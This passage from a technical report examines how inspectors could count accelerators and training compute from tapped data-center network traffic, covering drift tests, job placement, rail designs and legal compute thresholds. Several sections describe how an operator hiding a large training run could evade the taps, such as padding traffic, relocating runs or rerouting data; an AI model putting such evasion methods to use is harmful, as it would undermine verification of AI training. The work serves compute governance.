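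These labels were right for 96 percent of pairs in the one-minute test and for 99.6 percent with ten minutes of records. The improvement makes sense because a minute contains only two 30-second steps, so one incomplete step can change the most common count. With the repair from the previous section, which relabels any pair that other data-parallel links already connect, accuracy was 100 percent for every window length.

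The repair works because all the initial errors were data-parallel pairs labeled as pipeline pairs. If the software instead labeled just one of the eight pipeline links between two neighboring rings of the 512-accelerator job as data-parallel, it would treat both rings as one group and mislabel the other seven links too. An operator could cause this error by cutting pipeline transfers into unequal pieces.

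Finally, the software builds a timeline for each accelerator, treating the end of each data-parallel burst as the end of a step. Jiang and colleagues compared these timelines with logs from inside one 1,024-accelerator job and found an error within 0.3 percent. If the error is relative to the length of a step, it is at most about 0.09 seconds in a 30-second step.

LLMPrism builds these timelines only after it has decided which accelerators form a job, so it doesn't use timing to find the job's boundary either. An inspector could instead build a timeline for each accelerator first, then compare the timelines to decide which accelerators form a job.

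### The drift test

Suppose two groups of accelerators exchange no data with each other over the network, but both produce a burst of traffic about every 30 seconds. If they belong to one job, the offset between their bursts will be the same tomorrow as it is today. If they belong to separate jobs, their steps almost certainly differ slightly in length, so the offset will drift.

If one group's steps take 30.0 seconds and another's take 30.1, the second group falls 0.1 seconds further behind at every step. After 150 steps, or 75 minutes, it is 15 seconds behind, so one group's bursts start halfway between the other's. After another 75 minutes the bursts line up again. An inspector who looked only at the start and after two and a half hours would see them aligned both times.

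In general, if the steps last T and T + d seconds, the offset grows by d per step and reaches half a period after about T / (2d) steps. For steps of about 30 seconds:

| Difference in step length | Time until 1 second apart | Time until opposite phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
| 0.1 seconds | 5 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 0.01 seconds | 50 minutes | 12.5 hours |
| 0.001 seconds | 8.3 hours | 5.2 days |

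Comparing frequencies would be slower, because periods of 30.0 and 30.1 seconds differ by only 0.00011 hertz in frequency, and a Fourier transform needs a window of about two and a half hours to separate them. In the short windows that SkeletonHunter uses, both would appear as the same peak.

Bursts that start together once are weak evidence of a single job. Two unrelated jobs with the same 30-second period and random offsets start their bursts within one second of each other with probability 2/30, or about 7 percent. A building with 100 such jobs has 4,950 pairs, and about 330 of them would match by chance. Overlapping bursts are even weaker evidence. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) reports that production training spends 30 to 50 percent of its time on communication. If all of that communication crossed the network in one burst per step,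 two unrelated jobs with the same period would overlap in at least 60 percent of cases. The inspector therefore has to compare burst start times over many steps.

### Identical jobs

Two jobs with the same configuration can have the same average step length. This is common when a developer trains several copies of a model with slightly different settings to see which works best. The drift test then has no steady difference to detect, but small timing irregularities still shift the jobs' steps out of alignment.

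If the length of each step varies randomly with a standard deviation of s, and the two jobs vary independently, the typical offset after k steps is

s × √(2k)

With s = 0.1 seconds, two identical jobs that started at the same moment would typically be 1.7 seconds apart after 150 steps and 7.6 seconds apart after a day of 2,880 steps, by which point they would be visibly out of step. Inside one job, a delay to any member delays all of them, so timing differences between members don't accumulate.

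The inspector can also use the irregularities directly by recording the length of every step for each group and calculating the correlation between the two series. Over 100 steps, or 50 minutes, the correlation between two independent jobs will typically be within about 0.1 of zero. For groups in the same job, it should be close to 1 if step lengths vary by more than the timeline's error. A shared cause, such as a congested switch or a slow storage server, could slow two separate jobs at once, so a match across many small variations is better evidence than a match in a few large delays.

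This would separate the two 16-accelerator jobs in the earlier example, which run on the same four servers and which LLMPrism's grouping would merge. It would also defeat the trick of adding a spare accelerator to each rail's ring to make the server lists differ, because all eight rings would still have the same timing. Both tests need a much longer window than the one minute LLMPrism uses for grouping.

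### Schedulers that align separate jobs

Some software coordinates the bursts of unrelated jobs. Two jobs that send over the same network link at the same time slow each other down, but if one sends while the other computes, each gets the full link. Rajasekaran and colleagues showed this with two jobs training the image model VGG19. Delaying one job by 120 milliseconds reduced the 90th-percentile step time of both by a factor of 1.26.

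CASSINI automates the delay. It represents a step as a circle whose circumference is the step's duration, marks the bursts as arcs, and rotates one job's circle until its arcs fall in the other's gaps. If the steps have different durations, the circumference is their least common multiple, so jobs with steps of 40 and 60 milliseconds share a circle of 120 milliseconds. The scheduler converts the rotation into a delay for the job's next step.

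CASSINI keeps the offsets fixed with software on each server that corrects the timing when a burst starts more than 5 percent of a step away from its place. On a 24-server testbed, these corrections happened less than twice a minute. An inspector would therefore see a constant offset between two separate jobs, as within a single job. This can happen even between jobs that share no link. If job 1 shares a link with job 2, and job 2 shares another with job 3, CASSINI fixes the timing of all three relative to each other.

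Jobs with steps of 30.0 and 30.1 seconds would still drift apart under CASSINI, because it doesn't change the length of their steps. *Metronome* (Jiang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that removes such a difference by adding idle time to a lower-priority job when the mismatch is less than 10 percent of that job's period. If the 30.0-second job had the lower priority, adding 0.1 seconds of idle time per step would align the two and slow that job by 0.3 percent. An observer using the drift test would then count one job. The team tested Metronome on only four machines with GPUs.

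Separate jobs can also end up with the same step time without a scheduler. Zabreyko, Narang and colleagues (2024), in *MLCC*, changed the congestion control, the rules by which a sender adjusts its speed when a link is full, so that a job gets more bandwidth as it nears the end of its burst. That job then finishes its burst and starts the next one earlier, so the jobs' bursts move apart over successive steps. Most jobs settled into a stable pattern within about 30 steps, or 15 minutes if each step takes 30 seconds. In one test, three jobs that had steps of between 1.5 and 1.65 seconds when run alone all settled at about 1.7 seconds when they shared a link.

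In the same test, CASSINI lost its alignment after two steps. The jobs' bursts were too long to fit into each other's pauses, so the jobs slowed each other unequally and drifted from the planned schedule. Alignment created by a scheduler may thus be fragile, at least for jobs that don't fit together well. Such alignment also matters only where jobs compete for bandwidth. Zabreyko and Narang's team cite a study of Alibaba's clusters in which contention affected 36.3 percent of training jobs.

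These systems could lead an inspector to accuse an honest operator of running one large job. Stalls help distinguish one job from several. If one member of a job stops for ten seconds, every other member soon stops too. Under Metronome, the high-priority job keeps running while the other pauses to realign. Under MLCC, a stalled job frees bandwidth, so its neighbor should speed up. CASSINI's corrections would also leave small jumps in the offset that a single job would not produce.

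The rules of an inspection could let the inspector cause a stall instead of waiting for one. The inspector would choose an accelerator and have the operator pause it for ten seconds while the taps record which other accelerators stop sending. For a job of 1,024 accelerators, this would waste about 2.8 accelerator-hours. An operator hiding a large run could have the other accelerators send meaningless data during the pause. It could also constantly fill the gaps between bursts with such data, which would hide the training steps from a throughput monitor like SkeletonHunter. But a large group of accelerators that sends at a constant rate for weeks looks unlike the training jobs that Rajasekaran and colleagues measured, and the inspector could ask for an explanation.

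### Training without a shared step

The opposite error is to mistake one run for several jobs. In asynchronous training, groups of accelerators each train their own copy of a model for many steps without waiting for the others, and only occasionally combine the results. Between exchanges, the groups' timing drifts apart, as it would if they were separate jobs.

The timing may still reveal the exchange. Suppose two halves of a run have steps of 30.0 and 30.1 seconds and combine their results every 100 steps. The offset between their steps grows to 10 seconds over 50 minutes. If the faster half then waits for the slower one, the offset drops back to zero and starts to grow again. Nothing would cause independent jobs to show this sawtooth pattern, and a day of records would show it about 29 times. The faster half spends only 0.3 percent of its time waiting, so this wouldn't slow training much,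 though less frequent exchange may affect how well the model learns.

If neither half of the job waits for the other, the offset between them never resets, and the timing gives no sign that they are connected. The inspector would then have to rely on the traffic the two halves exchange, which is part of the wider problem of finding links between apparently separate jobs.

Reinforcement learning often combines both situations. The trainers keep a common step, so a timing test should group them correctly. The rollout copies each finish at their own time and would look like unrelated jobs. Only the transfers of new weights to the copies follow the trainers' timing. If the trainers send an update every five 30-second steps, each copy receives a large transfer every 150 seconds, and an inspector could search for that period across the building. This search would be much harder with the compressed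 updates mentioned earlier, which leave only about eight sampled packets each.

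## How job placement changes what the taps see

An inspector can group accelerators only by the traffic the taps record, and the operator's choice of servers for a job determines which cables carry the job's traffic. A leaf tap sits on the cable between a server and its leaf switch, and a spine tap sits on a cable between a leaf switch and a spine switch. Every transfer over the backend network passes a leaf tap, but many do not pass a spine tap.

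### The unit of a rail-optimized network

NVIDIA's reference design for clusters of H100 servers (NVIDIA, 2023) groups the servers into units of 32, or 256 accelerators, and gives each unit eight leaf switches, one per rail. An accelerator can reach its counterparts in the unit's other 31 servers through a single switch, but traffic to another unit has to go through the spine, even on the same rail. In clusters of up to four units, the network's management equipment replaces one server, so one unit has only 31.

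Tapping the spine instead of the server links saves few taps in this design. A cluster of four units has 1,024 cables between servers and leaf switches and 1,024 between leaf and spine switches. Many operators build cheaper networks with fewer cables to the spine. Zabreyko and colleagues simulated a cluster of 2,048 accelerators with one spine cable for every 16 accelerators. An inspector could cover that whole spine with 128 taps.

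### One job in three placements

Suppose a job uses 256 accelerators in 32 servers. Each server holds one copy of the model and splits every layer across its eight accelerators. The job combines gradients with one ring per rail, which makes eight rings of 32 members and 256 links in total. Nobody appears to have published tap records for the same job in different placements, so the numbers below come from counting links in this hypothetical job.

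In a packed placement, the operator puts the whole job in one unit. All 32 members of a ring share a leaf switch, so their packets go up one cable to that switch and down another, and spine taps record none of them. Leaf taps record all eight rings, and because the rings cover the same 32 servers, LLMPrism's method would correctly report one job of 256 accelerators.

**Split.** The operator puts 16 servers in each of two units, and every ring visits all the servers in unit 1 before those in unit 2. Each ring then crosses the spine once in each direction, so 16 of the 256 links cross it. Each of these links connects two accelerators, so the spine taps record traffic from 32 accelerators. If the rings all visit the servers in the same order, these 32 accelerators sit in four servers. On each rail, the taps record two pairs of accelerators, one where the ring leaves unit 1 and one where it returns.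 An inspector who grouped the pairs by their server lists would report two jobs of 16 accelerators.

**Scattered.** The operator uses the same servers, but the rings visit them in random order. The next member of a ring is in the other unit with probability 16/31, so on average 16.5 links per ring cross the spine, or about 132 in all. An accelerator stays hidden from the spine taps only if both its neighbors are in its own unit, which has a probability of

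(15/31) × (14/30) ≈ 0.23

The spine taps therefore reveal about 198 accelerators, in fragments that average three accelerators each. If all eight rings use the same random order, the inspector would report about eight jobs of 24 accelerators each.

| Placement | Links crossing the spine | Accelerators exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Packed in one unit | 0 of 256 | 0 of 256 |
| Split over two units, ring ordered by unit | 16 | 32 |
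| Split over two units, ring in random order | about 132 | about 198 |

Zabreyko and colleagues state that a ring sends one flow out of each rack it touches, regardless of the order of its members. The scattered case shows that this holds only if the ring passes through each rack once. Their system supplies a ring order when it launches a job.

### Other traffic patterns at the same boundary

Rings expose unusually few accelerators. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson et al., 2026) analyzes an alternative called recursive doubling, which suits networks of leaf and spine switches. In each round, every member swaps its running total with a partner, and the distance between partners doubles each time, so a group of 32 needs five rounds. If members 1 to 16 are in one unit and 17 to 32 in the other, the first four rounds stay inside the units, and the fifth pairs every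 member with one in the other unit. Spine taps would then record 128 links and all 256 accelerators.

Expert parallelism across all 32 servers would have the same effect. Even if the software keeps the traffic within rails, each accelerator exchanges data with 31 others, 16 of them in the other unit.

A job that uses pipeline parallelism can be split between units by model copy or by pipeline stage. Suppose the 32 servers hold eight copies of a model, each in four pipeline stages. If each unit holds four complete copies, the 32 gradient rings (one per stage on each rail) each cross the spine twice, which makes 64 crossing links and exposes 128 accelerators. If one unit holds the first two stages of every copy and the other holds the last two, the rings stay inside the units. The spine then carries 64 pipeline links between the second and third stages, which also expose 128 accelerators, plus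 some light traffic between the first and last stages.

An inspector who filters out the light pipeline links by volume would still see the 64 gradient links that cross between the units in the first cut, but would see no connection between the units in the second.

### Partial coverage and the edge of a job

With a leaf tap on every server cable, the inspector sees complete rings wherever the job is placed. Placement matters more when the inspector can afford leaf taps in only part of the building.

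Suppose an inspector has leaf taps in four of a cluster's 16 units. If the operator packs the 256-accelerator job into one unit, the inspector has a one in four chance of recording all of it and otherwise records nothing. If the operator puts two of the job's servers in every unit, the taps always cover eight of its 32 servers. Each flow record also identifies the accelerator at the other end, which adds about 11 more servers if the ring order is random. The inspector would then find about 19 of the 32 servers, but in several disconnected pieces of the ring.

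Packed jobs also have clearer boundaries. If a ring closes under one leaf switch and the cables above that switch carry no heavy traffic, the job can't extend to another unit over this network. An inspector can also learn from scheduling rules. The scheduler that Zabreyko and colleagues simulated, which resembles the widely used Slurm, first looks for racks with room for the whole job and chooses the one with the fewest free servers. If no rack has room, it takes the rack with the most free servers and repeats the search for the rest of the job. Under this rule, if a job spans racks, no single rack had room for it when it started. An operator hiding a run could ignore the rule.

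If taps on every spine cable record no heavy traffic, no job on that network is larger than one unit, unless it also communicates some other way, such as over the frontend network. Under the draft treaty's assumptions, a unit of 256 H100s would need 46 days to reach the banned level but only 11 hours to reach the level that requires approval. Spine taps alone could help enforce the ban but would miss many jobs that need approval.

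### Where jobs land in shared clusters

Operators of shared clusters can't keep every job packed, because they don't know which jobs will arrive next or when current ones will end. Zabreyko and colleagues analyzed a report from Alibaba and found that almost half of its jobs spanned several racks. In their simulation of 1,024 accelerators in 16 racks, up to 93 percent of the racks had more traffic to send to the spine than their cables could carry, even though the scheduler tried to keep jobs together.

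How much a spine tap records also depends on how busy the data center is. At 70 percent load, almost no jobs in the simulated cluster spanned racks, apart from two short bursts. At 90 percent load, an average of 77 gradient rings spanned racks under one existing routing method and 86 under another. Testing the taps at low load could therefore mislead an inspector about what they would record at high load.

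The paper proves that operators could place jobs much better. If an operator fills the racks from left to right, one job after another, each rack holds at most the end of a job from the previous rack, some jobs that fit entirely inside, and the start of another. At most two jobs therefore cross the edge of any rack, and spine taps would record nothing from the jobs that fit inside one. With eight-way tensor parallelism, each job that crosses has eight rings, so up to 16 rings leave the rack.

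In a rail-optimized cluster, two spine cables per rail switch would be enough if the software lined up each job's rings with the rails. Zabreyko and colleagues simulated a cluster of 1,024 accelerators with this design. The 99th-percentile slowdown across jobs was below 2 percent with their system and 51 percent with the next best one. Operators therefore have a financial reason to build networks whose spines carry little traffic. An inspector could tap such a spine cheaply but would learn less from it.

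### Jobs that move while they run

Zabreyko and colleagues move jobs that have already started to limit how many rings cross each rack's edge. When a new job pushes a rack over the limit, a controller calculates the fewest moves that would fix the problem. The server being replaced finishes its training step and copies its state over the network, then a replacement elsewhere loads the state and the job resumes. About 80 percent of corrections needed one or two moves, and the median move took less than 11 seconds. No job moved more than six times, and the worst-affected job lost 115 seconds over a run of more than five hours.

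These results come from simulation, with the time per move based on a five-server test. The paper describes migration as an unexplored way to reduce congestion in GPU clusters, so inspectors are unlikely to encounter this system soon. But jobs also change servers for other reasons. NVIDIA (2025) says its Mission Control management software continuously reassigns work to healthy servers.

A job's addresses can therefore change while it runs, and the inspector has to follow them to measure its duration. If one of a job's 32 servers changes, the old and new server lists share 31 of the 33 distinct servers, a Jaccard similarity of 0.94. After six such changes, the latest list shares only 26 of 38 with the original, and the similarity falls to 0.68. Comparing each minute with the one before is safer than comparing it with the start of the job.

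An operator with enough spare servers could also move a whole run at once, so that the old and new server lists did not overlap. A 46-day run that moved once a day would look like 46 unrelated one-day jobs, and each move would take perhaps ten seconds.

An inspector may be able to link the two sets of servers by tracing the copy of the job's state. In the prototype, one server training an 8-billion-parameter model sent 12 gigabytes to a staging server, from which its replacement read the data. A tap that kept one packet in 10,000 would collect about 290 packets from that transfer. However, an operator could save the state to storage over the frontend network, which the backend taps don't cover. The inspector would then have to notice that one job had stopped and another with the same size and step length had started elsewhere seconds later.

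### Networks with several planes

Operators have less reason to pack jobs on some newer networks. Khashab and colleagues designed NVIDIA's Spectrum-X network to perform consistently wherever a job is placed, which makes scheduling simpler. If operators then scatter jobs, more traffic will cross the spine.

Spectrum-X also spreads each transfer over many paths, which helps an inspector who can tap only some of the spine switches. NVIDIA specifies eight spine switches for a two-unit H100 cluster. If the network gave each transfer a fixed path, a tap on one of these switches would record the traffic on an average of two of the 16 crossing links in the split placement. If the leaf switches spread the packets evenly, the same tap would record about an eighth of the traffic on each of the 16 links. The researchers report that over 97 percent of production traffic can tolerate packets arriving out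 of order, so the network can spread nearly all of it this way.

Splitting the network into planes also reduces the number of switch layers it needs. Khashab and colleagues calculate that two layers can then connect up to 128,000 endpoints, which would otherwise require a third. In their larger three-layer networks, each spine switch still serves one rail and the rails meet only in the top layer, so an inspector looking for traffic between rails would have to tap there. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* also lists a twin-plane, rail-optimized network for the company's newest eight-accelerator servers.

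### Optical switches that redraw the network

Some data centers are replacing their top layer of switches with optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fiber to another. Each circuit directly connects two groups of servers, called pods. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes DELTA, a method that designs these connections for a particular training job. DELTA works out when each transfer between pods has to happen and how much a delay would hold up the training step, then calculates how many circuits to give each pair of pods.

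The switches can change their circuits within tens of milliseconds, but the equipment at each end takes several seconds to bring the links back up. Ye and colleagues say a typical training step takes only a few seconds, so they keep the connections fixed throughout each step.

In one example, a 7-billion-parameter model is trained on 16 accelerators spread evenly over four pods. The job runs two copies of the model, each occupying two pods. Every accelerator therefore combines its gradients with a counterpart in another pod, and taps between pods would record traffic from all 16. By contrast, in the ring that crossed between units in order, most accelerators had both neighbors in their own unit, so their ring traffic stayed inside it.

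An optical switch doesn't read packets, so it can't copy them for the inspector, who has to put splitters on the fibers instead. The packets carry their source and destination addresses, so the flow matrix stays valid when the circuits change. But a tapped fiber may then connect different pods, so an inspector who taps only a sample of fibers would need to log each change.

The circuits also limit how far a job can extend, because two pods that aren't connected by circuits, directly or through other pods, can't exchange data over that layer. A list of circuits would show the inspector which pods could share a job. The operator would supply the list, but the inspector could check it against the addresses on the tapped fibers.

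McClure and colleagues describe the network in Google's TPU clusters as a torus, in which each chip connects directly to two neighbors in each dimension. Optical switches can cut a slice out of a larger torus and join its edges to make a smaller one. A job confined to that slice can't use more chips than the slice contains. But the torus has no leaf or spine switches to tap, and a tap on a link between chips may also record traffic passing through to other chips.

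### Networks without a spine

Wang and colleagues propose a Rail-only design that removes the spine switches joining the rails. Each leaf switch in NVIDIA's H100 design has 32 cables to servers and 32 to the spine. If an operator used all 64 for servers, eight switches could connect 512 accelerators with no cables between switches. The split job described earlier would then run under the same eight switches as a packed one, and only the server cables would be left to tap. A larger cluster would have a separate layered network for each rail.

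Wang and colleagues estimate that the design cuts network cost by 38 to 77 percent, so operators might adopt it for reasons unrelated to inspection. With this design, the flow matrix can never contain links between rails, which would otherwise help show that a job's pieces belong together.

Because rails are regular, an inspector can tap fewer cables. If a job runs a ring on every rail, each ring passes through all of the job's servers, so the inspector could list the servers in each job by tapping a single rail. That would take 128 cables in a cluster of 1,024 accelerators. But an operator who knew which rail was tapped could avoid the taps by sending that rail's share of the data over the other seven, losing an eighth of the network bandwidth.

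### Racks of 72 accelerators

Racks that connect 72 accelerators by NVLink hide more traffic from leaf taps but make spine taps more useful. NVIDIA's design for GB200 racks groups eight racks, or 576 accelerators, into a unit, and its network has four rails, one for each accelerator in a server.

Each rack has its own leaf switch for each rail, so a leaf switch connects only servers that NVLink already joins, and traffic between racks goes through the spine. The design's text also says that servers on the same rail are one hop apart throughout the unit, but its count of 32 leaf switches per unit matches one per rack and rail.

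The job of 288 accelerators in four racks described earlier would send all 288 of its ring links across the spine, so spine taps would expose every accelerator, whatever order the rings used. An inspector could monitor fewer switches by moving up to the core layer. NVIDIA's 16-unit version, with 9,216 accelerators, has 512 leaf switches, 384 spine switches and 144 core switches. Taps on the core would record jobs that span units, but not those that fit within the 576 accelerators of one unit.

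### Which taps cover which jobs

NVIDIA's units of eight-accelerator servers have also grown. NVIDIA kept 32 servers per unit for the B200 but doubled the number to 64 for the B300. The Rubin NVL8 design that NVIDIA (2026) published in April has 72 servers, or 576 accelerators, per unit.

The table shows the job size above which taps are certain to record some of a job's traffic, assuming they cover every cable at that position and the job uses the backend network. Taps may also record traffic from smaller jobs, depending on their placement. The B300 and Rubin figures assume that each rail in a unit connects to one leaf switch, as in the H100 design.

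| Network | Taps on server cables | Taps between leaf and spine |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or B200 servers, 32 per unit | over 8 accelerators | over 256 |
| B300 servers, 64 per unit | over 8 | over 512 |
| Rubin NVL8 servers, 72 per unit | over 8 | over 576 |
| GB200 racks, 8 per unit | over 72 | over 72 |
| Rail-only, up to 64 eight-accelerator servers | over 8 | no such cables |

On eight-accelerator servers, spine taps are better for detecting large jobs than for measuring them. A job of 512 accelerators that fills two H100 units, with its rings ordered by unit, would expose only 32 accelerators to the spine taps, or 6 percent of the total. An inspector with a limited number of taps could cover the spine permanently, then put leaf taps in any units that exchange heavy traffic to find the full rings.

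## Estimating the number of accelerators

Once the inspector has decided which endpoints belong to one job, the simplest count of its accelerators is

N = E × a

where E is the number of endpoints in the group and a is the number of accelerators behind each endpoint. If every accelerator has its own NIC, a is 1, and a group of 1,024 endpoints is a job of 1,024 accelerators. Any error in a carries straight through to the estimate of the job's computation.

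### How many accelerators sit behind an endpoint

In the cloud that Liu and colleagues describe, 83.1 percent of containers had eight NICs, 8.9 percent had four, and the remaining 8 percent had some other number between one and seven. They say a container generally has as many NICs as GPUs, but do not report how often the two numbers differ.

An inspector could also count servers and multiply by eight, but this is less accurate. The published shares imply an average of 7.3 NICs per container, so treating every container as a full server would overstate the total by about 9 percent. The error should be smaller for large jobs, because customers mostly use the smaller configurations for debugging and testing.

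Other hardware arrangements change the ratio much more:

| Arrangement | Accelerators per endpoint (a) | Result if the inspector assumes a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One NIC per accelerator | 1 | Correct |
| Two accelerators share a NIC | 2 | Half the true number |
| One NIC with four ports, each with its own address | 1/4 | Four times too high |
| Full 72-accelerator racks, each sending through one server | 18 | One-eighteenth of the true number |

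Virtual NICs can inflate the count too. Liu and colleagues' cloud divides each physical NIC into 128 virtual ones, partly so that containers can share a NIC in the future. An inspector who counted virtual addresses could find several endpoints for one accelerator. Servers with idle accelerators cause a similar error. NCCL divides each collective among parallel channels, and *Demystifying NCCL* explains that each channel's traffic can leave the server through a different NIC, so four busy accelerators might send through all eight of the server's NICs.

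The last row of the table shows a way to hide accelerators. Four racks hold 288 accelerators, but NVLink lets those in each rack send their data out through the four NICs of a single server. The taps would then show 16 endpoints. The job would lose 17/18 of its network bandwidth, so this method suits only runs that exchange little data between racks.

The inspector can guard against these errors by counting the accelerators in each server or rack on the group's list. The job cannot use more accelerators than that total, regardless of how its NICs share the traffic.

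### A range when taps cover only some rails

Suppose the inspector has taps on one rail of eight, and they show a group of 128 endpoints in 128 different servers. The job has at least 128 accelerators. If it uses every accelerator in those servers, it has 1,024. With taps on m of the eight rails, E endpoints in the group and S servers on its list, the range is

E ≤ N ≤ E + (8 − m) × S

If a second tapped rail shows the same 128 servers, the minimum number of accelerators rises to 256 and the maximum stays at 1,024. If the second rail carries no traffic, the maximum falls to 896, unless the accelerators on that rail send their data through a neighbor's NIC. The formula also assumes that every server in the job uses at least one tapped rail.

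The inspector can narrow the range without more taps. The 128 endpoints come from data and pipeline parallelism, but the inspector still doesn't know how many accelerators each server contributes. That number is usually the tensor-parallel degree, and engineers tend to choose powers of two for it, so the job probably has 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 accelerators. If the inspection rules allow only one job per server, the inspector can use a power meter to check whether the other seven accelerators in each server are busy. If they are, the job has 1,024 accelerators.

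Without such a rule, the inspector could assume that the job is typical. If it resembled those in Liu and colleagues' cloud, 1,024 would be the most likely size, because most containers there had eight NICs. This guess is reasonable for an ordinary customer but poor for an operator who is hiding a run.

### Volume reveals the model's size better than the job's

A larger job might be expected to send more data on each link. But the ring formula, 2D(n − 1)/n for D bytes and n members, hardly grows once n is large:

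| Members in the ring (n) | Bytes each member sends |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 D |
| 8 | 1.75 D |
| 32 | 1.94 D |
| 128 | 1.98 D |
| 1,024 | 2.00 D |

Growing a ring from 8 members to 1,024 adds only 14 percent to the traffic on a link. The inspector also doesn't know D, the amount of data being combined, and a ring of 8 combining 1.14 gigabytes sends about as much per member as a ring of 1,024 combining 1 gigabyte. Trees don't help either, because each of a tree's n − 1 links carries D bytes up and D bytes down, for the same total as a ring.

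Engineers usually enlarge a job without changing D. *NIXT* (2026), which describes a tool for exporting NCCL's internal logs, covers training runs of NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 models on 2,048 GPUs. Adding GPUs mainly added copies of the model and pipeline groups, and each copy kept the same layout. Traffic on a link can therefore look almost the same in a job of 2,048 accelerators as in a job of 512.

The volume does indicate roughly how much of the model each accelerator holds. In the Llama 3 70B example from Zabreyko and colleagues, each accelerator sent about 6.6 gigabytes per step. For a ring of at least four members, D must lie between 3.3 and 4.4 gigabytes, or 1.65 to 2.2 billion parameters at two bytes each. Multiplying by the tensor and pipeline degrees, 8 × 4 = 32, gives a model of 53 to 70 billion parameters. The true figure is the top of the range because the ring had exactly four members.

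### Counting transfers on a single link

The size of individual transfers might be more informative than the total. Each member of a ring of n members sends 2(n − 1) equal pieces, so dividing the bytes it sends by the size of one piece gives 2(n − 1). If a member sends 1.75 gigabytes in pieces of 125 megabytes, it sends 14 pieces and the ring has eight members.

If this method worked, an inspector would need to tap only one link. It could even count accelerators that the taps can't see, because some rings pass through all the accelerators in a server over NVLink before crossing to the next server. Such a ring through four eight-accelerator servers would send 62 pieces over each network link, from which the inspector could infer 32 members. However, the method is derived from the algorithm, and nobody appears to have published a test of it on tapped traffic as of mid-November 2026.

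*Demystifying NCCL* supports the first half of the derivation. The library's ring all-reduce takes 2n − 1 steps, and in the last of them each accelerator only receives, which leaves 2(n − 1) sends. The difficulty is that NCCL doesn't send the pieces whole. It first divides the data among its channels. If a channel's share is larger than its buffer, it works through the share in repeated loops. *Breaking the Computation and Communication Abstraction Barrier in Distributed Machine Learning Workloads* (2021) gives a similar account, in which NCCL divides each buffer-sized tile among all members and channels. With c channels and L loops, the inspector's division gives

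2(n − 1) × c × L

which is too high by a factor of c × L. NCCL also moves large messages in slots of at most 512 KiB (about 524 kilobytes). If the eight-member ring sent its 1.75 gigabytes in transfers of that size, the inspector would count about 3,340 of them and infer a ring of about 1,670 members. A ring of 1,024 members combining the same gigabyte would give an estimate of about 1,910. The two results are close because the calculation is now measuring D.

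Other features of the library lower the estimate. By default, NCCL alternates between two sets of connections for each remote GPU and NIC, so an inspector who followed one set would see half the transfers. If the channels leave through different NICs, one link carries only some of the channels.

Small all-reduces are the most likely to give a correct count, because a piece that fits in one slot can be sent whole. A 1-megabyte all-reduce among eight members on a single channel would consist of 125-kilobyte pieces, and the count of 14 would be right. But for small messages NCCL often switches to a tree or to a low-latency protocol whose slots hold only 16 KiB of data. Each member in this example would also send only about 430 packets, and a tap that keeps one packet in 10,000 would miss all of them 96 percent of the time, so the inspector would have to record every header on the chosen link.

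Even a correct n gives the size of only one communication group. In the 512-accelerator job, each data-parallel ring has eight members, so the method would return 8. The inspector would still have to find the other 63 rings.

A cooperative operator could test the idea easily. The NCCL logs that NIXT exports include the number of accelerators and servers in each group, which the operator could compare with the number inferred from a tap. The same work found that a few combinations of group and message size made up most of the collective calls in a run, so it would need to check only a few cases.

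### Whether the total makes sense

The number of accelerators in a training job should equal the product of its tensor, pipeline and data-parallel degrees. Suppose the inspector counts 1,017 endpoints in a job on eight-accelerator servers. Since 1,017 is 9 × 113, it is not divisible by eight, and a job of that size could not use eight-way tensor parallelism. The most likely explanation is a job of 1,024 with seven endpoints missing from the records. The check would also raise suspicion if someone added one relay accelerator to each rail's ring to make a run look like eight jobs of 129 accelerators, because a job of 129 would have to divide its work as 3 × 43.

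Liu and colleagues found that customers request only a limited set of job sizes, often multiples of eight. Common sizes in their data include 128, 256, 512, 640, 720, 1,024, 1,280, 1,600, 1,800, 2,000 and 2,048. An estimate close to one of these sizes, such as 1,017, is more likely to be a miscount than an unusual job size.

Both checks catch stray or missing endpoints but not wrong job boundaries. Every multiple of eight passes the first check, because a job can have any number of data-parallel copies, so the check misses the loss of a whole server from the records. If the software merges two jobs of 512 accelerators, it reports 1,024, another common size. If it splits a job of 1,024 by rail, it reports eight plausible jobs of 128. A correctly reconstructed reinforcement-learning run may also fail the first check, because its trainers and rollout workers divide their work separately.

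### From accelerators to operations

The inspector can now use the formula C = N × r × u × t. For 1,024 accelerators that each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and run at 40 percent of it for 30 days,

C = 1,024 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives typical utilization for language models as 20 to 60 percent. The peak speed in the example is roughly that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit arithmetic about doubles it. The same 1,024 accelerators could therefore have performed between 5 × 10²³ operations (16-bit, 20 percent) and 3 × 10²⁴ (8-bit, 60 percent). If the inspector had taps on only one rail and couldn't rule out a job of 128 accelerators, the minimum would fall to about 7 × 10²².

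The estimated number of operations also depends on the run's duration. The earlier estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3 405B assumed 54 days. Liu and colleagues put the run at more than three months, and 90 days would give 5 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues calculate 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the size of the model and its training data. An inspector with taps in place throughout the run could measure its duration directly.

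### What the count means under existing rules

Training-compute thresholds in laws and proposals span four orders of magnitude. The highest is 10²⁶ operations. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than that, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Illinois law and New York's amended law take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

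The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations may change. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the figure when technical progress makes that necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. The EU also uses 10²³ operations as one sign that a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission raised this figure from a proposed 10²² after a consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

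The table assumes 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40 percent utilization, as in the example. Its last column uses 90 days because Erben and colleagues estimate that leading training runs usually last two to four months.

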